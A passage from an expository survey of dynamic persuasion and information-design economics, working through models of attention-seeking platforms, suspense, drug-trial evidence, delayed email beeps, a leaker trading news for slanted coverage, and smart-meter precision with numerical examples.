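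The 2022 draft notes that exchanging information for attention is inefficient. If the platform could charge money, it would sell the user the 73 percent article for up to 0.24.

The platform also has to know exactly how much the user values his time. If he values an hour at 2.1, he leaves at once when offered the article designed for a user who values it at 2. Suppose some users value an hour at 2 and others at 2.2, and the platform cannot tell them apart but wants to keep them all. It must then lower the accuracy to 0.90 and shorten the wait, and the more patient users gain 0.07. Hébert and Zhong assume perfect knowledge because they think platforms are trying to get it.

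### Which beliefs can the receiver pass through?

Hébert and Zhong call a belief decisive if the receiver stops there, and suspensive if he would still be willing to wait there for the sender's planned final beliefs. Under an optimal policy, the belief stays among the suspensive ones until it jumps to a decisive one.

For a user who starts at 1/2, the only suspensive belief is 1/2 itself. If he starts at 0.4 instead, the platform's best final beliefs are 0.15 and 0.85, which he reaches after 15 minutes on average. Every belief between 0.4 and 0.6 is then suspensive. His belief can move within this range because he is at least as uncertain there as he was at the start. Below 0.4 or above 0.6, he is too sure of his choice to keep waiting, so he leaves.

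A platform that cannot commit has less freedom. Suppose the belief moves from 0.4 to 0.5. The planned final beliefs are now worth 0.16 more to the user than choosing immediately, and the platform would be tempted to replace them with 0.08 and 0.92, which would eliminate that gain. The user's decision to start depends on the gain, so he won't start if he expects the switch.

The platform can avoid this problem by keeping the belief at 0.4, or by letting it jump only between 0.4 and 0.6, two beliefs at which the user is equally uncertain. The user then never has a gain that the platform could take away. Hébert and Zhong prove that the sender can always get her best payoff this way without commitment.

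### Useful depth or clickbait?

The information the platform provides also depends on which kind of attention it earns from. Suppose it could also tell the user about something irrelevant to his choice, such as a celebrity's holiday. If it earns equally from all information, it never provides irrelevant information, because that takes just as long to process as relevant information but gives the user no reason to stay.

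If the platform earns only from the irrelevant part, for instance because it contains the adverts, it gives the user exactly the phone advice he would have chosen for himself. It then mixes in irrelevant content until he gains nothing. In the example, he stays for 14 minutes on average and spends slightly more than half of that time on the irrelevant part. This assumes that he processes whatever the platform shows him, as he might if he couldn't tell the adverts from the articles.

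Hébert and Zhong apply the same model to a teacher whose students care only about passing a test. A teacher who values all learning equally covers only the test material, but in more depth than the students want. A teacher who values only material outside the test teaches just enough test material to keep the students from leaving.

### When belief cannot jump

The platform's policy depends on the user's belief jumping from 1/2 to 0.92. If the belief had to move continuously, as it does in a drug trial with many small results, it would pass through 0.73 first. At 0.73, even the best information the user could get is no longer worth the time it takes, so he would stop and buy the phone.

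The platform can therefore choose only final beliefs between 0.27 and 0.73. Because it wants him to process as much information as possible, it chooses the two endpoints, which are the beliefs he would choose himself. Continuous evidence at full capacity reaches them in an average of 7 minutes, the same as the jumps, so he keeps the whole gain of 0.24. Hébert and Zhong prove that with two states and continuous beliefs, a policy that is best for the receiver is also best for the sender.

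Jumps keep the user ignorant until the final answer arrives, so he never has the chance to leave with a moderately good one, as he would on every path if the evidence were continuous.

The 2022 draft also considers beliefs that can jump by at most d. The receiver never waits at a belief where he would have stopped his own search, so his final belief can be at most d beyond the belief at which he would have stopped. If jumps in the phone example cannot exceed 0.1, the final belief cannot exceed 0.83. When d is large enough, the limit has no effect and the sender can again take the whole gain.

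A similar limit appeared in the diffusion version of Che and colleagues' game, where the regulator never waited beyond the belief at which it would have ended its own trial. The firm in that game wanted approval, so it could do better by settling on a lower threshold. A sender who wants attention has no reason to stop early, so continuous evidence gives the receiver everything here but not in that game.

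This protection also depends on the sender earning from information rather than time. A platform that earned by the minute and could commit might begin with seven minutes of filler before letting the evidence flow. The user would be barely willing to sit through it, because the wait would cancel out the 0.24 he expects to gain. On average he would gain nothing overall, even though the belief would never jump.

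Irrelevant content can serve the same purpose as filler. Hébert and Zhong note that with more than two states, the sender can move the receiver's belief in directions that bring the receiver no closer to a decision.

### How long can a sender keep someone waiting?

Koh and Sanguanmoo drop the cap on information and let the sender value time in any way, as long as she prefers more of it. For instance, an advertiser may pay only for visits that last an hour. The sender then cares about the whole distribution of stopping times, and they work out which distributions she can produce.

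They show that she needs only simple policies. When the receiver stops, he knows the truth, and until then his belief follows a path fixed in advance, along which he never becomes less uncertain. To see why, take any policy and change it in two steps:

- Whenever the receiver would have stopped, reveal the whole truth instead. This makes waiting more attractive at every earlier date.
- Whenever he would have continued, send only a single message to wait, as in the method of Koh and colleagues. This makes deciding immediately less attractive.

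He still stops exactly when he did before. A further adjustment removes any stretch on which his uncertainty would fall.

Let φ(p) be the value of learning the truth at belief p instead of deciding there. The receiver keeps waiting at date t if

φ(p_t) ≥ c E[τ − t | τ > t].

For the phone user at 1/2, φ is 1 and an hour of waiting lowers his payoff by 2, so his expected remaining wait can never exceed 30 minutes. The platform can choose any distribution of stopping times that meets this condition at every moment. It cannot give nine users in ten the answer after one minute and the rest after almost five hours. The average wait would be 30 minutes at the start, but anyone without an answer after the first minute would face almost five more hours and leave.

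All three policies in the next table keep the user for 30 minutes on average and leave him with no gain.

| When the truth arrives | Chance that he stays an hour |
|---|---|
| After exactly 30 minutes | 0 |
| At random, at a constant rate | 0.14 |
| At a constant rate for 30 minutes, then after exactly 30 more | 0.37 |

A platform that values each extra minute less than the last should choose the fixed date, which has the least spread. One that values each extra minute more should choose the constant rate, which has the most spread. The last policy is best for a platform that earns only from visits of an hour or more. Nobody would agree at the start to a guaranteed wait of an hour, because the wait would be a loss of 2 and the answer is worth only 1. But someone who has waited half an hour without an answer will wait another half hour.

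Advertising breaks work the same way. If each advert lasts six minutes, watching one lowers the user's payoff by 0.2, and he will sit through it for a one-in-five chance of getting the answer at the end. If he doesn't get it, he can't recover the time he has lost and faces the same choice again, so he watches the next advert too.

Users who start with a favourite are harder to keep. At a belief of 0.3, learning the truth is worth only 0.6 to them, and their average visit cannot exceed 18 minutes. A platform that especially values long visits should immediately confirm the favourite for 40 percent of these users. The belief of the rest then rises to 0.5, and they stay for 30 minutes on average.

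### How to make a fixed date credible

A sender who promises the truth on a fixed date has a reason to break the promise when the date comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that she can remove that reason by releasing some of the information early. In their example, the receiver loses 1 if he makes the wrong choice and 1/9 for each period he waits. The high state has a prior probability of 1/3, so he is willing to wait three periods for the truth.

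If the receiver hears nothing for three periods, the sender will want to delay further. Instead, she can move his belief to 2/9 or 7/9 in the first period, to 1/9 or 8/9 in the second, and to 0 or 1 in the third. His risk of a wrong choice falls from 1/3 to 2/9, then to 1/9, then to 0. Each reduction of 1/9 exactly offsets what he loses by waiting one period, so he is always indifferent between waiting and deciding.

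This indifference makes the plan credible, as it does in the prosecutor's trial and in the plot twists of Koh and colleagues. It works because the sender cannot take back information once the receiver has it.

Some senders earn from both attention and the final decision, such as a shopping site that sells adverts and phones. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that mixing the two goals over time never helps when there are two states, two actions and a payoff that adds the two incomes. The site should either maximise attention as if the decision didn't matter, or stay silent until a fixed date and then persuade all at once.

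### Suspense and surprise

So far, the receiver has wanted information only to make a better decision. People also watch football matches and read mystery novels, where they have nothing to decide. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, propose that part of the pleasure comes from changes in belief:

- Suspense is measured by the variance of the belief the audience will hold one period later.
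- Surprise is measured by how far the belief has just moved.

Suspense depends on how much a viewer's belief may change next, and surprise on how much it has just changed. Suppose a viewer thinks a team has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a penalty kick will move this to 30 or 70 percent with equal probability. Just before the kick, the suspense is the variance of the viewer's next belief, which is 0.2², or 0.04. Just after it, the surprise is the size of the change, which is 0.2 in either case. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) found that this definition of suspense helped explain what players felt in an experiment based on blackjack.

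An author cannot create unlimited suspense. Because the reader's belief is a martingale, the variances of its steps add up, on average, to the variance of the final belief. In a murder mystery where the reader's belief starts at 1/2 and ends at the truth, the total is 0.25. If the reader's enjoyment rises less than proportionally with the variance in each chapter, the author should spread the variance evenly across chapters. Revealing everything at once is then the worst choice, as *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) notes.

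In a ten-chapter novel, each chapter should therefore use up 0.025. After the first chapter, the reader's belief that the suspect is guilty is 0.34 or 0.66, and after the ninth it is 0.03 or 0.97. The second chapter has a 15 percent chance of reversing the reader's opinion, by 38 percentage points. The last has less than a 3 percent chance of doing so, but the reversal would be 97 points. Plot twists become rarer and more dramatic as the book goes on, a pattern the paper also describes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015). Ely and colleagues conclude that most existing sports rules cannot maximise suspense.

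Their author wants to please an audience for a fixed length of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead let the viewer switch off, and their sender wants to keep him watching. Suppose an episode's entertainment value is the square root of its suspense, measured as variance, and the effort of watching subtracts 0.1 from the viewer's enjoyment. He needs a variance of at least 0.01 per episode to stay, so a total of 0.25 can keep him for 25 episodes, with zero net enjoyment. If he could choose the length of the series, with the suspense still spread evenly, he would choose six episodes and gain about 0.62.

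Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the costs and the value of information are suitably matched, the best policies for holding the attention of a viewer who likes suspense are the same as the credible policies for holding the attention of a receiver who wants to make a good decision. The sender can release the same amount of suspense in every episode and end on a known date, with the belief moving unpredictably until then, or she can leave the belief at 1/2 and give each episode a 4 percent chance of revealing everything. She again prefers the known date if each extra episode is worth less to her than the last, and the random date if it is worth more.

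### Moving the goalposts

A sender may want effort instead of attention. In *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), Ely and Szydlowski study a worker whose task may be easy or hard. A hard task takes longer. The sender knows how hard the task is and wants the worker to work for as long as possible.

Suppose an easy task takes three months and a hard one seven. The worker loses 1 for each month of work and gains 5 for finishing, so only an easy task is worth doing. If only a quarter of tasks are easy, the worker won't start without more information. If the sender reveals the difficulty at once, the worker does only the easy tasks, which comes to 0.75 months of work averaged over all tasks.

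The sender can do better by telling the worker at the outset that two-thirds of the hard tasks are hard. Half of the remaining tasks are easy, so starting one gives the worker an equal chance of gaining 2 or losing 2, and the worker is just willing to start. Once two months have passed, the sender can admit that a task is hard. Five months of work then remain for a reward of 5, so the worker is willing to finish. If the sender waits longer, the worker strictly prefers to finish. The average effort rises to 2.5 months.

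The early news makes the worker optimistic enough to start, and the bad news comes only when the worker is close to finishing. Unlike the phone user's waiting, the worker's past effort has brought the reward closer. So even after learning how hard the task is, the worker completes it, though it would not have been worth starting.

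## Would beliefs drift smoothly if the sender could choose?

Beliefs in a drug trial move smoothly because each patient's score carries little information and the scores arrive steadily. But a firm that designs its own research could look for rarer, stronger evidence, such as a biological test that settles whether the drug can work. Economists have mostly studied this choice for a single learner who gathers evidence for her own decision, so we start with her before returning to the sender.

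### Three ways to spend one budget

A fair comparison gives every kind of evidence the same budget. Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, works through a case in which a learner starts at a belief of 1/2 and wants to be certain. Her uncertainty at belief p is 4p(1−p), which is 1 at the start and 0 at certainty. Research can lower it by at most 1 a year on average. She has three simple options:

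- **Jumps.** She looks only for conclusive proof, which arrives at a rate of one a year. Until then her belief stays at 1/2.
- **Diffusion.** Her belief follows dp = ½ dB until it reaches 0 or 1.
- **Build-up.** After t years her belief is either (1+√t)/2 or (1−√t)/2. It creeps outwards and occasionally flips to the other side, like the reader's belief in the mystery novel. Both values have an uncertainty of 1 − t, so a flip brings her no closer to an answer and no further from one.

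Each option lowers her uncertainty by 1 a year on average, so each takes a year on average. The waits are very different, though.

| Evidence | Answer within a month | Answer within six months | Still waiting after two years | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 8% | 39% | 14% | 1 year |
| Diffusion | 0.1% | 31% | 11% | 0.82 years |
| Build-up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner whose beliefs diffuse almost never gets an answer in the first month, because her belief has to move from 1/2 to certainty in small steps. But if she still has no answer after a year, she usually has some partial evidence to build on, whereas a learner who relies on jumps has none and still expects to wait another year.

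### Why impatience favours jumps

A learner who discounts, like a sender who discounts, gains more from getting an answer early than she loses from getting it late by the same amount. She therefore prefers uncertain timing to a fixed wait of the same average length. At a discount rate of 1 a year, an answer after exactly one year is worth 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. An equal chance of an answer now or in two years also has an average wait of one year, but is worth 0.57 times as much as an immediate answer.

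At that rate, Zhong's learner gets 0.50 from jumps, 0.46 from diffusion and 0.37 from build-up. At 10 percent a year the ranking is the same, but the values are 0.909, 0.908 and 0.905, so a patient learner gains little by choosing one kind of evidence over another.

*Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2019) lets the learner choose when to stop and any process for her beliefs, including mixtures of jumps and diffusion. Zhong proves that with two states and a cap on how fast uncertainty can fall, jumps are strictly better than diffusion at every belief where she keeps learning, except possibly one.

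The proof treats a diffusion as an extreme kind of jump process. In the example above, the budget allows jumps of size z at a rate of 1/(4z²) a year, so jumps of 0.5 come once a year and jumps of 0.05 come 100 times a year. As the jump size shrinks to zero, the rate goes to infinity and the process becomes a diffusion. The learner therefore trades precision against frequency. The more she expects to gain from her decision, the more she loses by waiting, and the more precision she will give up to get news sooner. She would give up almost all precision only if she were about to stop learning.

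The best jumps confirm what she already leans towards. In Zhong's example, a firm choosing between technologies gives the most promising one a test that is hard to pass, and adopts the technology at once if it passes. The longer the technology goes without passing, the less sure the firm is of it. The firm then expects less from the decision, so it loses less by waiting and moves to even harder tests. If it comes to see two technologies as equally promising, it tests both in a balanced way, and its belief stays the same until one passes.

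### When a learner prefers a predictable wait

This result depends on discounting, and other attitudes to time can reverse it. Chen and Zhong (2024), in *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference*, study a learner who wants her belief to reach either of two thresholds and cares only about when that happens. They identify the plans with the most and least spread-out waiting times among all those that use the full budget.

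Under the riskiest plan, the sender always aims for whichever threshold the belief can jump to at the higher rate. Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, the belief starts at 0.7, and the budget is the same as before. News that lifts the belief to 0.9 would arrive at a rate of 6.25 a year, and news that lowers it to 0.1 at a rate of only 0.69, so she looks for the good news first. There is a 50 percent chance that none comes within 0.24 years. By then the belief has sunk to 1/2, and from that point she looks for both kinds of news, with an average further wait of 0.64 years.

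Under the safest plan, the build-up, the receiver's belief flips between 0.7 and 0.3, then between values further and further apart, until it reaches 0.9 or 0.1 after exactly 0.48 years. The riskiest plan also takes 0.48 years on average.

Chen and Zhong prove that the riskiest plan is best for any learner whose payoff is a convex function of the waiting time, as it is with ordinary discounting. The build-up is best if the payoff is concave, meaning that each further month costs more than the last. A deadline has a similar effect. If the learner in the first example must have her answer within a year, the build-up always delivers it, whereas jumps and diffusion each miss the deadline 37 percent of the time. (When only diffusion is available, Root's rule reduces the spread of waiting times but cannot remove it.)

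A learner's preference for a predictable date can also change over time. Sannikov and Zhong (2024), in *Exploration and Stopping*, show that she should then start accumulating evidence before the period in which she wants predictability, because building up enough evidence takes time. They also find that competition encourages jumps. In a research contest where the first to finish takes the whole prize, nobody can plan to finish on a known date, because a rival would accept slightly lower quality and finish just before. In equilibrium, every contestant pursues a rare breakthrough.

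### What if large steps cost more than small ones?

If each month of delay is equally bad for the learner, only the average wait matters. The learner is then indifferent between jumps, diffusion and build-up, as long as a large step uses the same amount of the budget as the small steps that lead to the same beliefs. The uncertainty measures used so far all have this property.

In *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, Hébert and Woodford (2019) use one function to give the cost of moving a belief from any value to any other. The function's curvature for very small moves gives the cost of a diffusion. They identify conditions on costs under which beliefs diffuse and others under which they make large jumps. With no discounting, the learner takes small steps if a large jump costs more than the equivalent small steps, and jumps if it costs less.

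Suppose, for instance, that a jump of size z uses 4z²(1 + z²) units of information, instead of 4z² as in the first example. The increase is negligible for small jumps but reaches 25 percent for a jump from 1/2 to certainty. Conclusive proof now takes 1.25 years on average, while a diffusion still takes one year. A learner who discounts at 10 percent a year gets 0.89 from waiting for proof and 0.91 from the diffusion. At a discount rate of 200 percent a year, proof is better again, with 0.29 compared with 0.27.

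This is compatible with Zhong's result, though the two seem to conflict. Zhong shows that, as long as the learner discounts, some jump process is better than diffusion almost everywhere for nearly all smooth costs. But the best jumps can be so small that beliefs diffuse for practical purposes. With the surcharge and a discount rate of 10 percent, the best jumps at a belief of 0.75 are only about 3.5 percentage points. Hébert and Woodford prove that, where costs favour diffusion, the jumps shrink in proportion to the discount rate.

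They consider discounting a minor force in many decisions because those decisions take only seconds or minutes. Discounting also implies that raising the payoff from every option by the same amount would make people decide differently. They dislike this implication and suggest testing it in an experiment. Without discounting, their model predicts the same pattern of choices as a static model with a suitable information cost, whether beliefs jump or diffuse. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at how long people take to decide.

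### Jumps in the drug trial

Sannikov and Zhong leave persuasion to future work, but we can use the same method for the firm that needs a regulator's approval. The regulator's belief in the drug starts at 0.3, and it approves the drug if that belief reaches 0.5. The firm treats 100 patients a year, so κ is 1. The patients' results raise Ψ, the expected log-odds in favour of the truth, by κ²/2 a year on average. Suppose the firm could replace the trial with any other research that raises Ψ no faster.

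It could look for news that lifts the belief p to exactly 0.5. The budget allows such news to arrive at the rate κ²p(1−p)/(1−2p)², which starts at 1.3 a year and falls as p falls. It could also build up evidence for a year and then apply or give up.

| Evidence | Approved within a month | Approved within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' results, published as they arrive | 0.3% | 34% |
| Jumps to 0.5 | 9% | 43% |
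| Build-up for a year | 0 | 49% |

If the firm never gives up, it eventually wins approval 60 percent of the time with either the trial or the jumps, as in the static model, and the regulator makes the same number of mistakes. The firm wins approval sooner with jumps. If it discounts at 10 percent a year, approval is worth 0.55 to it with jumps and 0.52 with the trial. The difference is proportionally much larger when the starting belief is low and the firm is impatient. At a starting belief of 0.05 and a discount rate of 1 a year, the values are 0.036 with jumps and 0.005 with the trial. Sannikov and Zhong find the same pattern for an investor with a poor prospect, who does best by "shooting for the moon".

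The main theorem explains the table. At every date, the information behind the decisions already made, plus the information held in undecided cases, cannot exceed the budget used so far. In the trial, beliefs about some undecided drugs have fallen to 0.1 while beliefs about others have risen to 0.45, and that spread has used budget without producing approvals. With jumps, all undecided drugs share one belief, so the whole budget goes into approvals. With a deadline, the build-up does better still, because a drug approved in March gets no more research that year. No plan within the budget can beat 49 percent by the end of the year.

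A firm that has only patients' results cannot achieve these figures by repackaging those results. If it published nothing for a year and then announced only a verdict, it would win approval 40 percent of the time. As we showed earlier, if the firm discounts and has no deadline, blurring or delaying the results is never better than full transparency. The firm needs a different kind of experiment to get the benefit of jumps.

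### Which results depend on smooth beliefs?

When evidence was slow, the firm selling its drug to a hospital stopped its trials at a belief of 2/3, because continuing would have immediately halved its expected sales.

Jumps in the belief remove this problem. Suppose the firm funds research that usually finds nothing but occasionally moves the belief from 2/3 to either 0.1 or 0.9. If the rates of the two kinds of news are in the right proportion, finding nothing leaves the belief at 2/3, and the firm keeps earning 1 a month. After news arrives, the firm earns 1.7 a month with probability 0.71 and nothing otherwise. That averages 1.20 a month, so the firm gains from the research however rarely news arrives.

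With a budget equal to one patient a month and a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the news takes an average of 25 years to arrive. Even so, the firm's value at 2/3 rises from 1 to about 1.05, and the hospital's rises from 0 to about 0.12.

The same method works at any belief where the concave envelope lies above the sender's payoff. She can hold the belief where it is, keep her present payoff, and run something close to the best static test at a low, constant rate. So if evidence is free and beliefs can jump, she never stops for good at a belief where a static sender would provide information. Escudé and Sinander find that slow evidence can lead to less evidence in total, and that a jump in the sender's payoff eventually prevents full disclosure. Both results therefore depend on ruling out jumps in beliefs. When beliefs can jump, slowing the evidence still delays it but doesn't necessarily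 reduce the total.

Other results still hold. The belief remains a martingale, so the envelope is still an upper limit on the sender's payoff, and a larger budget still cannot hurt her. The results for a firm that pays a constant cost per year also hold, as long as jumps draw on the Ψ budget. The firm that paid 0.05 a year would still give up at a belief of 0.044 and spend 1.8 years on average, because its expected cost depends only on the final beliefs. Only the variation in the length of its trials would change.

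When the sender wants attention, smooth beliefs give the phone user a chance to leave with a moderately good answer. Ruling out jumps in beliefs therefore protects the receiver in that model, but it can deprive him of evidence in the hospital model.

### Where each assumption fits

Diffusion suits evidence that comes in many weak pieces, such as recovery scores in a large trial. The same trial can also produce jumps, for instance if a patient has a rare and serious reaction that the drug almost certainly caused. So a model of whether a drug works might use a diffusion, while a model of whether it is safe might need jumps.

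The right model also depends on when decisions are made. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) models evidence that comes in lumps. Che and Mierendorff suggest that this fits a manager who decides only after monthly reports, and that a researcher who makes decisions every day needs a model with more gradual learning. But monthly reporting does not by itself make evidence decisive. If each report covers only a few patients, the manager's belief still moves in small steps, and a diffusion remains a good approximation.

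A scientific literature of dozens of modest studies moves beliefs gradually, which is the case Escudé and Sinander have in mind. Their model rules out a funder commissioning one decisive experiment instead. In the news, a series of opinion polls also moves beliefs gradually, much like a diffusion, but a leaked document or a court ruling can settle a question in a day.

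## How is information paced when the truth keeps changing?

All the models so far assume that the truth stays the same. A drug either works or it doesn't, and the receiver's belief stays where it is when the sender stops providing evidence. But the germs an antibiotic targets can become resistant, and later lose their resistance. A hospital that has heard nothing for a year should trust its last test less, so its belief changes even without new evidence.

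Suppose an antibiotic that works stops working at a rate of β = 0.10 a month, and one that has stopped working recovers at a rate of α = 0.05 a month. Let p be the hospital's belief that the drug works now. In a short time dt, p loses βp dt because the drug may have failed and gains α(1−p) dt because it may have recovered. So under silence

dp/dt = α(1−p) − βp = (α + β)(m − p), with m = α/(α + β).

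Here m is the long-run share of time that the drug works, which is 1/3. After a test shows that the drug works, the belief falls from 1 to 1/2 over 9.2 months of silence and then keeps falling towards 1/3. *Markovian persuasion with two states* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation to describe everything a sender can do. Her messages can move the belief up or down, but its average over the possible messages is, at every future date, the same as the belief under silence.

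### Delaying a beep

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies an employer who wants a worker to keep working. The worker stops to check email once he thinks it likely enough that a message is waiting. The employer sees messages arrive and decides when the computer beeps. Suppose messages arrive every 30 minutes on average and the worker stops when he believes the chance of a waiting message is 1/2. Ely's formulas for several beeping rules then lead to these averages.

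| Rule | Average time worked |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 21 minutes |
| Beep for every message at once | 30 minutes |
| Beep at once for 79 percent of messages, chosen at random | 35 minutes |
| Beep 21 minutes after the first message arrives | 51 minutes |

Without beeps, the worker's belief that a message is waiting reaches 1/2 after 21 minutes. With the delayed beep, a worker who has heard nothing knows that no message had arrived by 21 minutes ago, so the belief stays at 1/2 and work continues. When the beep comes, the belief jumps to 1.

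No other rule makes the worker more likely to be working at any moment than the delayed beep does. The worker works only if the chance of an empty inbox is at least 1/2, so by the formula from the static model, the chance that the worker is still working cannot exceed twice the chance that the inbox is empty. The delayed beep reaches this limit at every moment after the first 21 minutes, and before that the worker is certain to be working. The delayed beep is therefore the best rule however impatient the employer is.

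The worker in this model acts only on the current belief. According to *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023), an earlier version of Ely's paper found that the same rule is best when the worker thinks ahead, but this result is specific to problems with two actions.

### Revealing as little as possible

*Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014; published 2017) studies an adviser who earns a fee whenever an investor invests. It defines a greedy policy, under which the adviser makes investment today as likely as possible and reveals no more than that requires. If the investor is already willing to invest, the adviser says nothing.

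To apply this policy to the antibiotic, suppose the hospital uses the drug at beliefs of 1/2 or more, and the firm earns 1 a month from its use whether or not it works. After a test shows that the drug works, the firm stays silent for 9.2 months, until the belief falls to 1/2. Further silence would let the belief fall by 0.025 a month. To hold it at 1/2, the firm must sometimes release bad news that moves it to 0, a drop of 0.5. This news must arrive at a rate of 0.025/0.5 = 0.05 a month. While the drug isn't working, the firm therefore admits this at a rate of 0.1 a month, which gives an overall rate of 0.05 because the belief is 1/2.

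Once the hospital has stopped using the drug, the firm announces every recovery immediately, but it also makes an equal number of false announcements. Each announcement raises the hospital's belief to exactly 1/2, and one comes every 10 months on average. The hospital therefore uses the drug for an average of 20 months at a time, then stops for an average of 10. In the long run, it uses the drug two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third if the firm revealed every change and never if the firm stayed silent. Two-thirds is m divided by the threshold, as in the static model.

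The argument from the email example shows that this is the best the firm can do on every date. The argument works because the long-run belief, 1/3, is below the threshold. If the long-run belief were above the threshold, a belief that had just reached the threshold would keep rising, and the firm could not always reach the static limit. Renault and colleagues prove that with two states the greedy policy is still optimal in that case, whatever the starting belief, the discount factor or the rates of change.

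They explain that the adviser stays silent while the investor is investing anyway because anything the adviser could reveal today can wait until tomorrow. When the investor is not investing, the adviser faces a conflict, because information that wins investment today leaves less to reveal later. With three states, the adviser can do strictly better by saying nothing at first, even though this loses investment, as an example from Renault and colleagues shows.

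They think such cases are rare. They study chains in which shocks arrive at random and each shock draws a new state from the same distribution. The greedy policy is optimal in these chains, with any number of states, if the investor's belief starts at the long-run distribution. If it starts anywhere else, some optimal policy becomes greedy after a finite time.

### When the receiver can buy a little or a lot

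The greedy policy can also fail with two states if the receiver has more than two actions. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use the example of a winemaker whose wine varies in quality with the local climate. Suppose buyers take no wine if they put the probability of high quality below 0.4, three cases a year if they put it between 0.4 and 0.8, and four if they put it at 0.8 or more. Suppose also that without new information this belief moves 5 percent of the way toward 0.2 each year, and that the winemaker discounts at 5 percent a year.

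At a belief of 0.8, a greedy winemaker keeps selling four cases a year for as long as possible. She holds the belief there and lets occasional bad news take it down to 0.4, which happens after 13 years on average. Solving the example shows that she does better with milder bad news that takes the belief only to 0.5. This news has to come sooner, after 10 years on average, but she can then stay silent for eight years while the belief slides from 0.5 to 0.4, and sell three cases a year throughout. This policy is worth 3.00 cases a year, compared with 2.95 for the greedy one.

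Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal for beliefs up to the first threshold above the long-run belief, if each extra step in sales is worth less to the sender than the one before, relative to the rise in belief it needs. Between higher thresholds, the sender should say nothing when the belief is just above the lower threshold and split the belief when it is closer to the upper one.

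Splitting a belief moves it to its long-run level faster than silence does. When the belief is below that level, the sender wants it to rise, so speed helps her. When it is above, the belief is falling, and she has to weigh the extra sales from splitting against a faster fall. In the wine example, a winemaker who used the greedy policy everywhere would lose less than 2 percent at a belief of 0.8 and 3 percent at 0.5.

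### Information as a reward

The receivers in these models ignore what they might be told later. In Ball's model, the receiver looks ahead and the sender sees his actions, so she can reward or punish him with future information. One of Ball's examples is a leaker who offers a news outlet further leaks in return for slanted coverage.

Let θ measure how favourable the facts are, and suppose it follows a Brownian motion whose variance grows by σ² a month. The outlet chooses its coverage a and loses (a − θ)². The leaker loses (a − θ − B)², so she wants coverage that is more favourable than the facts by B. She also wants the coverage to follow the facts, which gives her a reason to share what she knows. If she couldn't see the coverage, she would reveal everything at once.

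Suppose the leaker keeps the outlet fully informed, asks for a slant of b, and threatens to stop all leaks if it refuses. Agreeing adds b² a month to the outlet's loss. If it refuses, its error variance grows by σ² each month, averaging σ²/r with the usual discount weights. It will therefore accept any slant up to σ/√r. The leaker can demand this forever, even though the outlet always knows the present facts, because the facts keep changing. If B is no larger than σ/√r, she gets everything she wants.

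If B is larger, she can get more slant for a time by holding back a stock of old news and releasing it gradually. Let v be the outlet's error variance. The outlet is just willing to go along when

rb² = σ² − dv/dt.

The term σ² is what the outlet would lose by missing new events, and −dv/dt is the rate at which the leaker runs down her stock. Ball solves for the best policy, which for this process has a slant of

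b = (σ/√r)e^(r(T−t))

until a date T, and σ/√r from then on. Putting this into the equation for v gives an error variance equal to that of someone whose latest news is

(e^(2r(T−t)) − 1)/(2r) − (T − t)

months old. The table shows the result when the leaker wants twice the slant she could sustain forever, the outlet initially knows very little, and both discount at 10 percent a month.

| Month | Slant, as a multiple of σ/√r | Outlet's uncertainty, in months of missed news |
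|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| 6.9 onwards | 1.00 | 0 |

The leaker can carry out this plan by reporting the exact facts with a delay that shrinks to zero. For about the first two and a half months, the delayed report would have to cover a time before the start, so she gives a noisy report of the starting position instead. If the outlet already knew the starting position, she would begin with no private information to offer it, so she would keep it fully informed from the first day.

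Ball shows that in this case the leaker needs to commit only one period at a time, because she never promises the outlet more than it would get by walking away. If she knows about several topics, she should hold back news about the most persistent one longest, since that news stays useful for longer and the outlet will slant its coverage more to get it.

The leaker's delay has a different purpose from the employer's delay in Ely's model. The employer's delay is constant and keeps the worker at the point of indifference, while the leaker's delay shrinks because ignorance also makes the coverage worse for her.

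### Choosing the instrument once

In *Continuous-time persuasion by filtering*, the sender makes a single decision, the precision of a measuring device, and the device then runs without her. This makes commitment automatic and allows for a receiver who plans ahead and whose actions change the state itself. In one application, an electricity producer chooses how accurate to make smart meters. A household's consumption X wanders randomly around a habitual level and returns to it at a rate k, and the household can also push it up or down at a cost. It sees only the meter reading M, where

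dM = hX dt + dB

and h is the meter's precision. The household's best estimate of X comes from the Kalman–Bucy filter, the continuous-time version of Bayes's rule for linear systems with normal noise. If the random changes in X have a variance of 1 per unit of time, the error of this estimate settles at a variance of

(√(k² + h²) − k)/h².

With k = 1, this value is 0.50 without a meter, 0.41 when h = 1, and 0.24 when h = 3. The household never becomes certain, because consumption keeps changing while it learns.

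Better meters do not change average consumption in this model. Households delay their laundry but still do it, so only the variance falls. Suppose producing x costs g₀x + g₁x² and the price per unit is p₀ + p₁x. With average consumption fixed, each unit of variance adds g₁ − p₁ to the producer's net cost. If the price rises with demand as fast as the unit cost does (p₁ = g₁), steadier consumption is worth nothing to the producer. The paper concludes that when electricity is correctly priced, meters bring no social benefit by changing behaviour. This conclusion does not cover their other uses, such as detecting fraud.

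In the second application, a regulator decides how strictly companies must measure their carbon footprints, and each company wants its own to be below the industry average. Precise information lets companies coordinate on a higher average, which makes it cheaper for each to look clean by comparison. The regulator may therefore prefer looser rules even when precision is free. If companies did not compare themselves with one another, only the cost of information would justify less than full precision.

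### Truthful updates at unequal speeds

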